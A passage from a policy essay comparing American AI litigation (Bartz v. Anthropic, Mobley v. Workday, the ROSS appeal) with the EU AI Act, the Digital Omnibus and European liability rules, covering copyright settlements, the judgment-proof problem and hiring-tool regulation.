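*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest payment so far without making training unlawful. Three authors sued in 2024 over Anthropic's use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training and on how Anthropic had obtained the books. He held that training Claude on the books and scanning print copies that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library was not.

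The piracy finding was expensive because copyright law lets a court award $750 to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringes, without proof of financial loss. The class action covered about 482,000 books, so potential damages ranged from more than $360 million to more than $70 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

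Developers can draw a usable rule from *Bartz*, which is to pay for their copies. But the case settled before an appeals court could review either half of the ruling, and the settlement did not bind owners who opted out. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reported that one owner who opted out, the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*, sued Anthropic and seven other companies in March 2026.

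The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) has summarised the three main rulings, which point in different directions. The table adds the ROSS appeal.

| Case | Ruling on fair use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Training was not fair use | Appeals court agreed in September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use; the pirated library was not | Settlement |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training is usually not fair use, but Meta won on a thin record | Trial scheduled on other issues |

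The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly "transformative", meaning it uses the work for a new purpose. That favours developers, but it is only part of the fair use test. Alsup and Chhabria, who sit on the same court and ruled in the same week, disagreed about market harm. Chhabria thought a flood of AI-written books could damage authors' sales even if no AI book copied their words. Alsup thought copyright law did not protect authors from that kind of competition.

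The parties supply the evidence on this point, as one would expect from Kagan's account of litigant activism. In October Judge Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI's lawyers had said that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding, which the author denies. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike it.

The ROSS appeal has settled little beyond its own facts. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a copyright owners' group, reads the decision broadly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule against copyright in ideas that writers can express in only a few ways. ROSS's system was not generative, so Judge Stein can distinguish the case fairly easily.

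In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024) explains why this problem goes beyond copyright. Judges rule on the facts in front of them, and other courts may then apply the ruling to systems that work differently. Similar plaintiffs file in a few districts, so the rules may neglect everyone else. Existing precedent also determines which harms count. For instance, in a suit over GitHub's coding assistant, a judge dismissed privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified a concrete enough injury. Solow-Niederman also lists benefits of lawsuits. They bring problems to public attention, reveal how private AI systems work and may be the only practical option when legislatures are deadlocked.

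People outside a case can try to inform the court. Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals, including librarians, actors, economists and members of Congress. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position that neither side holds. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Such briefs reduce the problem of narrow representation, but mainly for people who can afford a lawyer or belong to a group that has one.

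### Cost

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader case against governing AI by tort. An AI product often passes from the laboratory that built the model to a firm that adapts it and a platform that offers it to the public. When the product hurts someone, the parties may spend years arguing over which company was at fault. Because companies cannot estimate their liability, they pay more for insurance and hold back useful products. R Street thinks only large companies can survive this. It prefers disclosure rules that grow stricter with risk, standards written by industry and cheap ways to resolve common disputes, with courts enforcing standards that companies already know.

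ROSS's case supports the point about small companies. Three computer science students founded the company, and it closed more than five years before the appeals court ruled. ROSS lost on the merits, but a start-up with a good defence might also have closed before it could win.

*Bartz* reflects better on litigation because it shows that a class action can compensate a very large number of people at a modest cost per claim. The judge set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, which is less than 7 per cent of the settlement. That excludes what Anthropic paid its own lawyers, and fees usually take a larger share of smaller settlements.

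AI makes class actions easier in some ways and harder in others. If one algorithm replaces hundreds of loan officers, the people it wrongly rejects may all have the same complaint. If a chatbot talks differently to each user, their complaints differ too, and a judge may refuse to hear them together. Legislators can give claims more in common by holding the developer responsible, rather than each business that uses its system, or by not requiring plaintiffs to prove that the system caused each individual injury.

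Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that many enforcers are worth the trouble. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she opposes the industry's requests for its own federal regulator and for preemption of state law, because companies could capture a single regulator. If state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also enforce the law, a captured agency cannot block all enforcement. She points out that lawsuits forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

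The New York Times case illustrates her argument. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, but it cannot drop the newspaper's suit. No single official can settle the matter for OpenAI, which is the drawback Kagan emphasises.

State legislators have the same disagreement about whether AI bills should include a private right of action. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and Texas's of 2025 left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas California's companion-chatbot law lets injured people sue. Supporters of private suits doubt that attorneys general have enough staff or will to pursue most violations. Opponents fear that lawyers will look for technical breaches that hurt nobody.

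An older Illinois privacy law gives both sides some support. Since 2008 it has let people sue companies that collect face scans or fingerprints without consent, for $1,000 a violation, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one class action and shut down its face-recognition system in 2021. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and no attorney general sued under it until 2022.

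But in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, the restaurant chain sued in the case, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited each person to one award. Private plaintiffs were much quicker to enforce the law, but legislators had to fix the damages rule. States that want private enforcement of AI laws would do well to set that rule carefully at the start.

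### Discovery and candour

A lawsuit can influence a company long before a verdict. Discovery can expose internal emails and test results, and a judge can penalise a company for destroying relevant records. A developer that knows this has a reason to fix a danger its engineers have found.

A company also has a reason not to write the danger down. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee. Honest internal warnings help plaintiffs prove both, and could expose the company to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' chief lawyers to press for less candour.

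That is a prediction, and they give no example of a laboratory that has softened its records for this reason. They also mention that a history of warnings and safeguards could instead help a company show it took care. Silence is also legally risky, since a court can find a company negligent for failing to discover a danger it should have known about. Still, the worry is reasonable, because safety work depends on engineers telling their managers bad news.

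Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from damages suits, so investigators can explain a crash without deciding who pays. Legislators could protect AI incident reports the same way and still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying evidence.

Discovery also informs the public less than it might. R Street complains that confidentiality agreements often keep secret what lawsuits uncover. The problem is worse when a case settles before trial, as *Garcia* did.

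### Harms too large to pay for

Liability has a more basic weakness when a harm could exceed everything the defendant owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care about harm above that amount and will spend too little on prevention.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution would save society twice what it costs. But the firm can lose only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. It saves $400 million, on average, by skipping the precaution.

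This happens even if every victim sues, every court rules correctly and the firm calculates perfectly. In practice, some victims would not sue and others could not prove what caused their injuries, which would weaken the incentive further.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth more than $50 billion. The largest AI developers are worth far more than that, so the example fits a start-up better than it fits Google. For a company of Google's size, the problem arises only with much larger catastrophes.

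In The Capitol Forum, Teachout gives a different reason to trust liability. Companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares to the public, and she expects investors to refuse to fund a product that could bring ruinous lawsuits. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they too have no financial reason to worry about damages beyond that amount. The spending figures Wilf-Townsend cites also suggest that the threat of lawsuits has not deterred many investors.

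Compulsory insurance could help. If the firm in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion without the precaution and far less with it, so the firm would spend the $500 million on the precaution. But the insurer would need to judge a risk that has no history of claims, check that the precaution worked and be able to pay out $100 billion. Private insurers were unwilling to cover the full risk of a nuclear accident, so Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957.

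Punitive damages add nothing after a catastrophe that has already bankrupted the firm. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using them earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Suppose the same model also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident instead, and the precaution would prevent that too. Punitive damages of about $4 billion for the small accident would make the precaution worth buying. But that is about 80 times the harm, and the Supreme Court has said punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

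Courts seldom step in before harm occurs. A federal plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a 1 per cent risk to everyone rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. State attorneys general can sue over false safety claims without waiting for an accident, but they still need a misleading statement or some other breach of existing law.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives one reason to prefer advance rules and one to prefer liability, and both apply to frontier AI developers. Advance rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, because an official can require a $500 million precaution whatever the firm is worth, but liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them.

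## How European rules set in advance compare

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to govern AI through rules set in advance. It adapts European law on toys, lifts and medical devices, which requires a company to show that its product meets requirements before selling it. Legislators set the requirements, but companies do much of the checking, which draws on their knowledge of their own products but also lets them judge those products leniently.

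### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Examples in the European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, include AI in robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs for recruiters. Systems with limited risk mainly face transparency rules (users must be told that a chatbot is a machine), and most other software has no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Their developers must document them, and the developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

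Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the provider must write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, declare how accurate the system is and design it so that a person can override or stop it. The provider also needs a quality management system covering tests, data and incident reports. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system.

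The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, though an outside body assesses some biometric systems and regulated products. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the text, says the procedure for hiring tools "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", the Act's name for an outside assessor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality system, documentation and development process. The shortage of outside assessors that World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* describes therefore does not delay hiring tools.

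Many of the requirements are vague, such as the one that a system reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning such phrases into technical standards, and the law presumes that a provider who follows a published standard complies with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, reports that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished.

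The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were missing and member states were late in setting up their authorities, according to the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring tools would have applied.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
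| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That criticism is fair for the high-risk duties, which the Omnibus mostly left unchanged, but it changed enforcement substantially. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models, now also has sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest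 online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises, and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

The EU AI Act resembles Kagan's bureaucratic legalism, in which officials apply detailed rules from above, more on paper than in practice. No official has to approve a hiring tool before it goes on sale, whereas a medicines regulator has to approve a drug. Standards committees outside government fill in much of the detail. The AI Office can also make a company's own promises binding, which is closer to negotiation in Kagan's table. The Act is highly formal but only moderately hierarchical, at least until an authority opens an investigation.

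### A hiring tool in Europe

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The EU AI Act exempts some providers from the high-risk duties if they document that their system poses no significant risk, but this exemption does not cover tools that profile individuals. The provider must look for bias and correct it, and may process sensitive data to do so, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, under strict safeguards. It must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs it controls for at least six months.

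Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, according to *Article 26* on the AI Act Service Desk, the EU's official help site. The same article, as reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, also requires employers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

A national authority can ask for the documentation, investigate, and order the provider to fix or withdraw the tool. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; for a large company, the higher of the two limits applies. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documentation through that authority.

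A rejected applicant can demand much less. They may complain to the authority and, under the AI Act's *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that this right matters only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not already require an explanation. The GDPR may apply more widely than it first appears, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and the same reasoning could cover a hiring score.

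BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair decision unless they know the reasons for it. But an explanation of one rejection rarely proves discrimination, which usually shows up only when many applicants are compared. Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice rejected, claimed the right to know whether it had hired somebody else. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that she had no such right, although a national judge could count the company's silence against it.

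The AI Act provides no compensation for the applicant. They would have to sue under national discrimination law, where awards are often small. In Germany, someone who would not have got the job even without discrimination can recover at most three months' pay.

Many tools may also stay exempt from the Act's high-risk rules for years. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 until its design changes significantly, and new customers can keep buying it. Software companies revise their products constantly, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but the provider will be the first to judge whether a revision is significant.

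### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American case began in 2023, when one applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. He alleged that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Employers that used the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

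Mobley's first problem was that Workday was not the employer. American discrimination statutes bind employers, employment agencies and their agents, and do not mention software suppliers. The judge dismissed his original complaint but allowed him to amend it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, then filed a brief on his side. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The EU's AI Act avoids that argument by giving the supplier and the employer separate duties.

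In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must join individually. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" at this stage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that a stricter review comes after discovery, when employers typically ask the court to break up the group. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did.

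Discovery in *Mobley v. Workday* was slow. The plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class was due in January 2026, but a week before the deadline they asked for six more months. They said that Workday had handed over material late or incompletely and that they had postponed "virtually all depositions" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026). In June the judge refused to throw out the claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

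On 10 November Workday opposed the wider class, which would cover race, sex, age and disability, and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that the three disputed features came from two companies, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

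That last comparison proves little, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected or ignored, whatever software the employer used. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and with them off. But Workday says the discovery data do not include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age or offer an opinion on causation. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case.

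Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### The two systems side by side

| | AI Act, for hiring tools | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, before sale | A rejected applicant, after the alleged harm |
| Who pays | Provider and employer pay to comply; fines go to public funds | Each side funds its lawyers; Workday compensates applicants only if it loses or settles |
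| What becomes public | The system's registration and any penalty decisions of the AI Office | The complaint, the rulings and most of the legal arguments |
| When companies know the rule | In outline since 2024; the technical standards are unfinished | Discrimination has been illegal for decades; no appeals court has settled the supplier's liability here |

The European rules address two of the gaps that have held up Mobley's case. An employer would have to tell applicants that AI was involved, and the system would keep logs, so it should be easier to establish whom the tool had scored. The provider would also have to check the system for bias before selling it. But the documentation is for officials, who may never ask for it, and logs kept for six months would be of little use in a lawsuit that takes four years.

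The American case has made public some details about one supplier, Workday. They show that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that the three disputed features compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application fits the vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. A European registration entry is unlikely to attract the same hostile scrutiny, but every new high-risk tool will have one, whether or not anyone sues over it.

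### Is Europe really stricter?

In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) find the American approach "more stringent in practice" than the EU's because it is more enforceable, contrary to the usual picture of a strict Europe and a lax America. They compare policy style and regulatory style, roughly how governments habitually make policy and how they design and enforce rules. In their account, the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, which is hard to adapt later. American legislators wait until a specific risk is clear and act sector by sector or state by state. The scholars also find that the American approach makes learning easier, because states can copy one another's successes.

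The point about learning is plausible, because the EU needed a new regulation just to move the Act's deadlines, whereas American states can try several rules at once. But the same regulation also added the ban on AI-generated intimate images only two years after the Act took effect, so the European system is less rigid than this suggests.

The claim about enforcement is harder to assess because Europe's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started to apply. In *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, a conference version of the work, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein said that much would depend on how the EU implements and enforces the Act. American rules can be weak in practice too. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, which is stricter on paper than European self-assessment. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster,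 Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall within its definition, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

*Mobley* supports the three scholars' argument in one respect, because it rests on general laws that predate modern AI and that any applicant can invoke. The scholars rely mainly on state and sectoral legislation, so their argument would be stronger if they gave private lawsuits more weight.

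Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, raises a different objection to the European model in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that risk regulation aims to reduce harm across a whole population and does not compensate the people who are still hurt. She also argues that it lacks the feedback tort law provides when injured people bring forward harms that nobody had predicted. The hiring tool example supports her first point, since fines under the Act go to public funds. Her second point needs some qualification, because European providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. But this feedback comes from the companies with the most reason to play a problem down.

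Other writers defend the European approach as a matter of rights. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* describes dignity, privacy and non-discrimination as values that many Europeans will not trade for technological progress. By contrast, Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag of Emory University conclude in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) that the EU uses the language of rights to justify rules that mainly manage systemic risk and keep institutions stable. They compare European and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation.

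The argument is largely right about the AI Act. The provider of a hiring tool owes nearly all its duties to officials, and the applicant's main personal right is to an explanation from the employer using the tool. The argument fits European law as a whole less well. The GDPR gives individuals a right to compensation, and in discrimination cases, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it.

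### Europe's own lawsuits

Europeans also sue over AI, and sometimes get a ruling sooner. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine song lyrics. A year later a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. The New York Times sued OpenAI almost a year before GEMA did and is still waiting for a ruling on fair use. The German case was much narrower and had no American-style discovery. The ruling was open to appeal, but it gave developers a clear statement of one court's view.

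The EU is about to make suits over physical and psychological injury easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so courts will not have to work out whether an app can be a product, as the judge in *Garcia* did under Florida law. Injured people will not have to prove carelessness. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act could help a victim win.

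The directive will not help the rejected applicant, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link between the fault and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement.

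These changes bear on an older dispute about Kagan's theory. In *Eurolegalism* (2011), the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argues that the EU is developing its own form of adversarial legalism, for much the same reasons Kagan gives for the American one. The EU divides power among many institutions and has few officials of its own, so it writes detailed laws and relies on private parties and courts to enforce them. Opening national markets to foreign firms has also weakened the informal understandings through which governments used to regulate. Kelemen expects the European version to be milder than the American one.

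Kagan accepts that European law has moved somewhat toward adversarial legalism. But in *Globalization and Legal Change* (2007), he doubts that it will become American, because national institutions and habits are deeply entrenched. European countries have strong ministries, social insurance and career judges. Most also make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, and few allow punitive damages.

The product liability rules support Kelemen's argument because they import limited discovery. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive supports Kagan's, as does the Omnibus, which responded to enforcement problems by giving officials more power rather than giving individuals a right to sue for damages. Companies can challenge the AI Office's fines before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them. This gives the largest developers a reason to bring in their lawyers but does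 not help applicants.

Collective actions could make private lawsuits more important in Europe. A 2020 directive requires every member state to let approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many people, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since July 2026. The organisation controls the case, whereas in America a law firm usually does, and it can face a large bill if it loses. Because the directive protects consumers, it may not cover people looking for work. Some countries go further. The Netherlands lets foundations claim damages for whole groups, not only consumers, and these groups can include Dutch residents who have not opted out. A Dutch foundation could therefore try to bring a case like *Mobley*, although it would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law until the Act's rules for hiring tools take effect.
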